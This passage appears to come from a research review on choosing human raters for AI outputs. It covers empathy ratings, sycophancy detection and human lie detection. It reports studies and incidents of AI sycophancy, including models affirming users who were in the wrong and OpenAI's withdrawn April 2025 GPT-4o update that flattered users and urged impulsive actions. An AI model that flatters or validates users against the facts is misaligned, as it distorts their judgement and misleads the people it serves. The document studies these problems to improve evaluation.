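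It is unclear how much of the real gap is harmless in this way. Crowd workers read the dismissive replies as validating, which suggests that some of it isn't. A later experiment is somewhat reassuring. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each consoled three AI partners who described troubles at work or at home. An AI judge scored the conversations on the six Lend an Ear questions. Independent lay raters then compared pairs of conversations and tended to pick the higher-scoring one as more empathic.

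Comparing replies may be what helped, since being generous to both doesn't affect which one a rater chooses. Developers often collect comparisons to train reward models, so the crowd's inflated scores may matter less in practice than the kappa of 0.33 suggests. But a rater who mistakes a dismissive reply for a validating one will still do so in a comparison.

In the same experiment, some participants received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. Of these, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who watched two short instructional videos and 2.9% of those who had neither. A brief lesson can therefore change how people write supportive messages, especially if it concerns their own mistakes. The researchers did not test whether it also made them better at judging other people's messages. People who described themselves as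 empathic were no better at expressing empathy, which is a reason to be careful about choosing raters who say they are good with people.

### Whether the experts were right

All of these comparisons treat the experts as the standard. The three experts also co-wrote the paper and belonged to the team that introduced the Lend an Ear framework, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared outlook. However, coders in communication research normally practise together until they reach a set level of agreement, and these three did not. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard 0.58 as a low estimate of what experts can achieve.

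Higher agreement would still not show that the ratings are accurate. Northwestern University's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), says that AI models judged empathy "much better than their non-expert counterparts". That is true if the experts' judgments are treated as the correct answers.

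In one collection, Perceived Empathy, the people who had described their troubles also rated how far the replies made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, which covers six of the nine questions. They are surely a good authority on their own feelings, so their ratings are another possible standard for judging the other raters. Median kappa with these recipients was 0.33 for the crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts, although the experts agreed with one another fairly well on the same questions.

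Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's advantage is an illusion. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to complain about a stranger's attempt to help. Crowd workers also gave high scores, possibly for a similar reason. Two groups that both inflate their ratings will give similar scores even if neither can tell a good reply from a bad one. The way weighted kappa is calculated supports this suspicion, because it lowers a strict rater's agreement with a lenient recipient even when both rank the replies in the same order. A correlation would have ignored that difference in level and shown whether the crowd or the experts were better at ranking the replies, but the researchers report this comparison only in kappa.

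Another possibility is that experts and crowds were measuring different things. The experts scored replies against a written framework, a theory of what good support contains. The crowd may have been closer to predicting the effect on the recipient. Someone who just lost a job might hear goodwill in a clumsy "we all wish things were different" and feel better for it. There is independent evidence that people mean different things by empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) cites research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience.

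Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If the recipients' scores are just polite, a developer should trust the experts. If the scores are sincere, experts are poor judges of how a reply feels to its recipient, and a developer who wants users to feel heard should ask people who resemble those users. But feeling heard is a limited goal, as in the case of the café owner, who would probably have given the assistant's reply the top score for validation.

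### Clinicians as raters of AI replies

Researchers and developers have often asked mental-health clinicians to rate AI replies to users in distress. Clinicians have domain expertise in depression and suicide risk, but they are also trained in how to listen and respond, so their ratings cannot show which kind of expertise matters.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 100 mental-health professionals through Upwork, which also supplied the EPITOME raters, and checked their credentials. The professionals rated answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from an online therapist and three from language models, and the raters did not know that any came from a model.

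OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians while revising ChatGPT's behaviour, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, depending on whether the conversation concerned severe mental illness, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

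In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots on eight qualities, including empathy, after a 90-minute session practising with the scales together. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 conversations between AI systems and simulated patients on 47 items covering the patient's risk and the quality of the replies.

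| Study | Raters per item | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | Alpha of 0.83 for empathy, 0.72 for harmful or dismissive language |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | 71–77% reached the same verdict, uncorrected for chance |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | Alpha of −0.02 for empathy, −0.20 for boundaries |
| Vowels and colleagues | At least 3 | 89.4% gave identical ratings, uncorrected for chance |

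The two percentages are hard to interpret because they don't account for chance agreement. In OpenAI's review, agreement of 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians had called half of the responses desirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they had called 80% desirable. The 89.4% in *K-Bench* has the same weakness, and agreement there was only 65.7% when clinicians had to grade the severity of a patient's suicide risk.

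It is more puzzling that clinicians agreed very well about empathy in one study and no better than chance in another. The replies they rated probably explain part of the difference. Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the variation in the ratings as a whole, so it falls when the replies are much alike. Li and colleagues calculated it separately for each question, across four answers that differed a great deal, with average overall ratings from 2.60 out of 5 for the online therapists to 4.29 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Jafari and colleagues used only chatbot replies, most of which their psychiatrists thought fairly good. With replies that similar, modest differences between raters would be enough to make alpha very low.

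But the psychiatrists also had differences of principle. One of them gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, meaning clarity about the chatbot's limitations. This psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and few replies contained one. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this colleague rated 4, the stricter psychiatrist rated 163 a 2. Their average ratings for empathy also differed by 1.24 points.

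In interviews, the three described different priorities. The most lenient looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again, and the strictest stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings gives a number that represents nobody's clinical judgement. An average of 3 for boundaries, for instance, would match neither of the two psychiatrists' ratings. The researchers also doubt that further practice sessions would help, since one side would have to give up a defensible view.

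This seems too pessimistic about boundaries. Whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI is a policy question, which a developer can decide before asking raters the simpler question of whether the reminder is there. *K-Bench* moves toward this with its 47 items, and clinicians gave identical ratings 89.1% of the time on those about autonomy and boundaries. It is less obvious how a developer could define a warm reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies about suicidal thoughts and replies about hallucinations.

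Clinicians also noticed faults that AI judges missed. Li and colleagues asked nine models to rate the same answers, and all nine gave them top marks for avoiding harmful language, including the ones clinicians had flagged.

### Do lay raters and clinicians see the same warmth in AI text?

None of these clinician studies gave the same replies to crowd workers, but medicine has a partial comparison. In an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues, three clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum as more empathic than physicians' answers. Ruben and colleagues showed 65 of those questions, each with either the ChatGPT or the physician answer, to 1,454 people recruited online, who imagined being the patient. They also rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic, at an average of 3.25 out of 5 against 2.60 for the physicians'.

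Lay raters and clinicians thus agreed on the broad question of which source sounds kinder. Most of the literature reports similar results. A meta-analysis, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that 13 of 15 studies reported significantly higher empathy ratings for AI. But in those studies, as in Ruben's, the raters were not the patients who had asked for help.

Lay impressions also depended on who people thought had written the reply. Participants gave the same chatbot answers an average of 3.65 for empathy when they believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. A developer who wants ratings of the words alone should therefore hide or standardise the source.

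Ruben and colleagues also trained eleven undergraduates to code the answers for 13 features, such as reassurance, validation and signs of hurry. Five or six students coded each answer, and their agreement was excellent. The students found more validation and reassurance in the chatbot's answers, and far fewer signs of hurry. This suggests that raters need not be communication experts to identify the features of a warm reply, provided that someone has defined those features and several raters look for them.

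However, those ingredients explained lay impressions of the physicians' answers better than those of the chatbot's. Groups of the coded features accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for physicians' answers, but only 22% for the chatbot's. Both figures are rough, since there were only 65 answers from each source, but they are a reason for caution about applying expertise in human writing to AI text. A line of reassurance in a physician's hurried message may show that the writer made an effort, and readers respond to it. A chatbot can add such a line to every answer without effort, so readers may learn much less from it.

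## Recognising sycophancy: users, outside readers and expert testers

A chatbot can reassure every user, including those who have good reason to worry. A rater has to see that the user needed to hear something else before they can call the reassurance sycophantic. Training may help raters see this, and it may also help if the plan, essay or quarrel under discussion isn't their own.

### Several behaviours with one name

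In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours that researchers call sycophantic in two ways. A model may favour the user's position, such as a claim or an opinion, or the user as a person. It may do either openly, through agreement or praise, or indirectly, through framing, omission or tone. They then asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics to rate 24 short descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives an example of each kind of behaviour and the average rating for all behaviours of that kind.

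| | Open | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the user's position | Drops a correct answer when the user objects (1.13) | Selects information that supports the user's opinion (1.20) |
| Favours the user as a person | Gives unwarranted praise (1.15) | Uses deferential language (0.14) |

The experts considered open and indirect support for a user's position equally sycophantic. They hardly counted indirect deference to the person as sycophancy.

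The café reply, for example, fits two of these descriptions. A rater could see it as leaving a false premise uncorrected, which favours the user's position and which the experts would probably call sycophantic. But a rater could also see it as sparing the user's feelings, and the experts rated replies of that kind close to neutral.

Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed a good deal about what it is. The average of all 106 ratings ranked the behaviours very stably, with a reliability of 0.960 out of 1. The reliability of a single expert was only 0.184, meaning that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. By the standard formula for averages, a panel of five such experts would reach about 0.53, and it would take about 18 to reach 0.80. Experts might agree more about whole conversations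 than about one-line descriptions. Still, if a developer hires a single specialist in sycophancy, the ratings will largely reflect that person's definition.

Automated tests also rank models differently. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic covered by ELEPHANT, which measures social validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

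Communication researchers have studied flattery for much longer than AI researchers have. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on their work to explain that flattery often consists of accurate statements that exaggerate merits or omit faults. Knowing this may help a rater spot flattery. But *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise from language models inflates the quality of the user's work, which a domain expert is better placed to judge.

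### What outside readers notice

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer, such as a discussion of a quarrel between friends. Its developers wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's conduct, based on earlier research and dictionary definitions. They tested and revised these with 877 people from an online recruitment site, in three separate samples. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers kept eight statements, which fall into three groups:

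- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

For two of the samples, the researchers used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them, and checked readers' ratings against those instructions. Readers with no special training told the two kinds of chatbot apart well. The average sycophancy scores for the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations in one sample and 1.57 in the other. If the scores follow normal curves, a randomly chosen score for a flattering chatbot would exceed one for a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time in the first sample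 and 87% in the second. Readers with no special training therefore seem adequate for recognising blatant flattery in someone else's conversation.

Outside readers who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples. Those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, and readers who saw more of it also found the chatbot more empathic. Outsiders may therefore object to a chatbot that grovels but not to one that pleasantly never questions the user.

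None of the eight statements concerns whether the user was right. A chatbot that supports someone who has behaved well will therefore score high on uncritical agreement, even though its support is deserved. This limitation comes from using a scale that needs no right answer, so a high score is a reason to look more closely at the facts.

The researchers also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models' ratings separated flattering from challenging chatbots by 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations, and the researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. But the test was easy because the challenging chatbots had been instructed to challenge, so an AI judge that checked only whether the chatbot ever disagreed would have done well.

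The excitement scores also suggest that the AI judges rated the chatbots differently from people. In one sample, people gave the flattering chatbots an average of 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the challenging ones 3.51, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. The AI judges may have rated every statement based on one overall impression of each chatbot. They also rated many more conversations than people did, which could explain some of the difference.

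### What flattered users notice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied users who receive sycophantic answers. They first compared the answers of 11 models with human responses to requests for personal advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since on general requests for advice people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of those cases.

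These figures cover only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly did not affirm what the user had done. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that human annotators could reliably tell these two apart, but could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. Indirect sycophancy is therefore hard to label even for people looking for it.

In the study's live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified or to one that treated it as unjustified. People who talked to the first, sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13%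 more inclined to use it again.

The comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people who resented an unfair attack. No one had independently judged these conflicts either, so the experiment cannot show which chatbot left people closer to the truth.

The two other experiments give better evidence that sycophancy distorts judgement. They used four disputes from Reddit in which the community had sided against the author, and 1,605 participants imagined being the author and read a single reply. A sycophantic reply made them feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but were no more swayed by it. A friendlier style did not change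 the reply's influence on their judgement either.

In their written impressions, participants in the live experiment who used the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or fair about as often as those who used the critical one. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. That goes a little too far, because each participant used only one chatbot and nobody asked them to look for flattery. But the flattery would be easy to miss. When one user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, a model replied in the language of a thoughtful adviser, calling this "unconventional" and attributing it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

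Studies of other subjects had similar results. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants saw chatbots that agreed with their politics as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users of an objective assistant gave it an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective assistant.

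Comparing two chatbots helps only some users recognise sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and half reported no difference between them. Those who noticed a difference didn't mention that the more sycophantic chatbot had led them to rely on it too much.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some users catch sycophancy. Many react to stock phrases such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others submit writing whose quality they already know, pretend to be a second person, or compare the answer with books and other chatbots. These other methods rely on outside information or a small experiment rather than skill at judging tone. The café owner could run such an experiment by submitting her plan as a rival's.

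### Raters who choose between answers

Raters who compare answers for training data may not be the users being flattered, and may not be looking for flattery either. In an early study of such raters, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the answers in 15,000 comparisons from a public data set of crowd workers' preferences. It used 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but the effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more popular.

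In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

None of the raters was the user who held the false belief, so their mistakes are hard to blame on vanity. They also couldn't check facts online or by other means. Outsiders who don't know the answer can still be persuaded by a well-written defence of a wrong answer.

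More recent work separates deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public data sets. An AI judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In earlier test cases, the judge had matched the researchers' own majority verdicts 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

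| Data set | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. The worrying figure is the 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where raters are real users. Recruited raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement with such claims.

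The three data sets differ in their raters, their questions, the models that answered and the instructions to raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast between users and outsiders to all these differences together, so it doesn't establish that users reward flattery and outsiders don't. Their results make it doubtful that human preferences always push models towards flattery. They also give developers a reason to check separately how raters judge answers to users who are wrong.

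Well-meant instructions can make sycophancy worse. In the same study, an AI model wrote marking criteria for 20 values that the researchers had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small language model trained by AI judges using such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The experiment involved no human raters, but a developer who asks people to reward supportive answers may get a similar result.

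### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Expert testers and users reacted differently to an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. The details come from OpenAI's own account, published about a week after the release.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well in the company's automated tests. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the existing one by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

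OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it went with the numbers. It began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

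In OpenAI's account, the expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o but didn't identify it as sycophancy, so the account doesn't show the company ignoring experts who had detected the problem. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The testers were experienced model designers, and nothing in the account suggests that the company chose them for training in psychology or rhetoric.

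A single correct warning is also weak evidence that testers can tell bad versions from good ones, because a tester who finds every new version slightly off would have been right about this one too. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it does not say how often testers had misgivings about versions that turned out well.

Even if the testers were more perceptive than the users, expertise is only one possible reason. The testers knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, and they were at work rather than looking for comfort or advice. The company also wanted their view of the model's behaviour, whereas users mostly showed whether they liked an answer. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible whichever explanation is right, but it doesn't show whom to hire as testers.

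### Separating expertise from distance

If an interpretive expert finds more sycophancy in a stranger's conversation than the user did, the reason could be her training or the fact that she wasn't the one being flattered. The Social Sycophancy Scale paper suggests that outsiders may be more sensitive to flattery than its recipients, but only outsiders rated the conversations, so the study could not test this.

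An experiment could separate the two by varying both. Researchers would recruit generalists and interpretive experts and ask each to submit a piece of their own work, such as a business plan. Domain experts would first assess each piece to set the reference standard. An assistant would then send each author either a fair assessment or one that hides a serious fault in the work. Some of the work should be excellent, so that high praise is sometimes correct and the researchers can count false alarms.

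The author and two outsiders, one a generalist and one an interpretive expert, would each rate the assistant's reply. All three would see the same work and judge whether the reply makes the work sound better than it is. The table gives three possible results, with invented values of d-prime, the measure of discrimination.

| What makes the difference | Generalist, own work | Generalist, another's work | Expert, own work | Expert, another's work |
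|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Expertise only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Expertise, but only when the work is one's own | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If recognising sycophancy depends only on distance from the conversation, a developer can hire any careful outsiders and save the cost of experts. That cost may be worthwhile if only expertise matters. A third possibility is that experts resist flattery about themselves but are no better than generalists at judging replies to other people. Developers would then gain little by hiring experts as outside raters, although teaching users what experts know might protect them.

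Outside readers can also be at a disadvantage, because they don't know everything the author knows about the work. A novelist may know that she rushed the chapter a chatbot calls masterly. The outsiders should therefore receive the author's background notes with the finished piece. Otherwise the researchers couldn't separate the effect of being flattered from the effect of knowing more. They could also add a group of domain experts, who might do better than both other groups simply by spotting the hidden fault.

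Researchers could assign the replies at random but not people's professions, so interpretive experts may differ from generalists in age, education or patience as well as training. Giving a random half of the generalists a course on flattery and persuasion would be a cleaner test of training, though a short course can't provide the experience gained over a career.

Another useful and inexpensive variation would be to have some outsiders rate the reply as if the work were their own, much as the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF chose answers as if they had written the requests. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' Reddit experiments had no stake in the disputes either, yet they rated sycophantic replies as better after imagining themselves as the author. If imagining themselves as the user is enough to make raters less discerning, developers could improve their data just by changing that instruction.

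## Detecting lies: professional experience and training

Unlike a flattering reply, which can be entirely true, a lie in the ordinary sense is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Psychologists have tested for decades how well students, police officers, judges and other psychologists recognise lies, so there is far more evidence on whether professional experience and training help people detect lies than on whether they help people detect sycophancy. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human speech and writing, and the few studies of lies told by language models are recent.

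### How well people detect lies

In a typical experiment, researchers record people lying or telling the truth, for instance about an opinion or something they did. Other people watch, listen to or read these statements and decide which are lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines the results of such experiments from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements without special aids or training.

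On average, participants classified 54% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. These rates give a d-prime, the measure of discrimination, of about 0.20, far below the 1.10 of the two invented raters described earlier.

Participants also tended to believe what they heard. In an even mix of truths and lies, people with these success rates would call 57% of the statements true. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) explains this truth bias with truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed. According to the theory, people generally assume others are honest, because deception is quite rare and a few prolific liars do most of it. They doubt a speaker only when something makes them suspicious.

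Assuming that others are honest serves people well in daily life, but a rater's job is to find the exceptions. Someone who reads hundreds of harmless answers a week has little reason to suspect the next one. A developer can warn raters about deception, but the warning may only shift their response bias, so that they call more answers deceptive without getting better at telling which ones are.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them. This is mildly encouraging for raters of AI text, who work without visual cues, but they also lack vocal cues.

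### Whether professionals do better

*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants to see what kind of person is good at detecting lies. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. Accuracy was also not significantly related to experience, education, age, gender or confidence. The result for psychologists matters most here, because a developer might think of hiring them, as experts in interpretation, to look for dishonest answers.

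One objection is that professionals can't use their skills in these experiments. Aamodt and Custer point out that outside the laboratory, people often catch a lie because the story makes no sense, the speaker avoids the question, or the account conflicts with what the speaker or somebody else said earlier. Experts may also know how the speaker normally behaves, and the speaker has something to lose. Most of the studies lacked these conditions. They show that professionals are no better than other people at judging a stranger's short statement, but not how well professionals judge a whole case file.

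Some individuals may be good at detecting lies even though no profession is. Bond and DePaulo examined this in a second meta-analysis (2008), which covered 247 samples with 12,704 participants and 6,060 speakers. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results. The table shows how reliably the analysis could measure four characteristics. A value near 1 means that people keep their rank from one set of statements to another, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly luck.

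| Characteristic | How researchers measure it | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's ability | Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.22 |
| Participant's credulity | Share of verdicts that are "truth" | 0.75 |
| Speaker's detectability | Share of participants who judge the speaker correctly | 0.70 |
| Speaker's credibility | Share of participants who believe the speaker | 0.81 |

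Some people are consistently more trusting than others, and some speakers consistently seem more honest, but there is little sign that people differ consistently in their ability to tell lies from truths. People who were good at recognising truths were not better at recognising lies (the correlation was −0.09).

Because reliability is low, anyone who picks raters by a test score can expect most of a high scorer's advantage to disappear on a second, similar test. Suppose the average on a lie-detection test is 54% and one candidate scores 70%. With a reliability of 0.22, the best estimate of that candidate's second score is just under 58%.

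Law and colleagues suspected that the content of a statement might mask differences in how sensitive people are to voice and expression, so they asked English-speaking psychology students to judge people speaking German. A second group, of native German speakers, did a similar task in their own language. The researchers found no meaningful differences in ability among the judges in either group. As the title of their paper suggests, the outcome depended more on the speaker than on the judge.

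If the same is true of AI outputs, careful and careless raters alike will believe a model that writes credibly, so replacing the raters would change little.

### The dispute over "truth wizards"

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan tested about 20,000 people from many backgrounds and reported that about 50 of them, whom they named "truth wizards", could identify deception with at least 80% accuracy. Secret Service agents were the most skilled group, while psychiatrists and law enforcement personnel did no better than first-year college students. O'Sullivan described the wizards as highly attuned to facial expressions, body language, and ways of talking and thinking.

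The psychologists Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that the wizards' scores could be due to chance. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, if 20,000 people who can only guess take a test of ten statements, about 5.5% of them, or 1,090 people, will get eight or more right. If these people take a second test of the same length, about 60 will reach eight again and could easily be mistaken for experts. This is why a few dozen high scorers in such a large group are weak evidence of a rare gift. The calculation does not show that the wizards were lucky guessers, because Ekman and O'Sullivan used their own tests and selection procedure.

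O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had criticised a chapter about the first stages of an ongoing research programme. Gary Bond, a different psychologist, later tested 112 law enforcement officers and 122 undergraduates under a stricter protocol. He found two people who were exceptionally fast and accurate, both correctional officers.

Rare experts may therefore exist. But two people in 234 is less than 1%, and most members of the same profession lack the skill, so a developer could find such experts only by repeated testing. It is also unclear how much of their skill would carry over to a chatbot's replies, which offer no facial clues such as a brief look of fear.

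### Wrong cues or weak cues

People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze, or because liars give little away even to those who look for the right ones. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), using the lens model that the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in 1952.

In the model, a speaker's behaviour is a lens through which an observer tries to see something hidden, in this case a lie. The researcher first calculates how well a set of cues, such as hesitation or eye contact, predicts which statements are lies. This is the strength of the cues. The researcher then calculates how well the same cues predict the observers' verdicts, which shows how consistently observers rely on them. Finally, the researcher compares the two predictions to measure matching, which is high if the behaviour that makes a speaker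 look dishonest also goes with lying.

When observers have no information apart from the cues, accuracy is the product of these quantities:

accuracy = strength of the cues × matching × consistency of the observers

All four are correlations, so accuracy here means the correlation between verdicts and the truth. The table uses invented values to show the implications for training.

| Situation | Strength of the cues | Matching | Consistency | Accuracy |
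|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers use wrong cues | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Observers use nearly the right cues | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Training makes the matching perfect | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Liars give more away | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

A course on valid cues would more than triple accuracy for observers who start with the wrong cues. For observers who already use nearly the right cues, it would raise accuracy only from 0.22 to 0.24, while stronger cues would double their accuracy.

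Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues when judging whether someone is lying. They first analysed how 66 cues were related to people's verdicts in 153 samples. People took a speaker for a liar mainly when the speaker seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). When the researchers compared these cues with the ones that actually accompany lying, the two sets correlated at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another, and the full lens model showed a very strong match. They also conclude that liars don't behave very differently from honest people. They therefore think it is easier to improve lie detection by increasing that difference than by teaching observers what to look for.

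Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, describes a survey in 75 countries in which the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact. But in Hartwig and Bond's analysis, eye contact was only weakly related to people's verdicts (−0.15). People apparently do not know which cues they use, so a developer who asks raters to explain their verdicts in writing should not assume that the explanations describe what persuaded them.

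Raters' first impressions aren't necessarily reliable. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, Levine (2019) argues that disciplined, effortful thought is generally more accurate than intuition. He is unconvinced by the evidence that unconscious or indirect judgements detect lies better than deliberate ones, as some researchers have proposed.

### What training achieves

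Training has a small to medium effect on how accurately people detect lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained people with an untrained control group. Overall, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained person would do better than about 63% of untrained people.

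A gain of 0.33 standard deviations is smaller than it sounds, because untrained people's scores differ mostly by luck. In a test of 20 statements, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the gain would be a little under 4 points.

The researchers could look at lies and truths separately in eleven of the studies. Training improved the recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but had almost no effect on the recognition of truths (0.06). If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have recognised fewer truths. For example, if they had gone from catching 47% of lies to 53%, their recognition of truths would have dropped from 61% to about 55%. Their recognition of truths did not drop on average, so training seems to have made people somewhat better at telling lies from truths.

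The content of the course also affected which skills improved. When trainers taught cues to honesty rather than deception, participants improved only at recognising truths. A developer who mainly fears missed lies would therefore need a different course from one who wants fewer false alarms.

Courses based on what people say had larger effects than those based on gestures, expressions or tone of voice. This is good news for a developer, because raters of AI text have only the words to judge. Merely telling participants whether their verdicts were right had a small effect.

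### Training in verbal content

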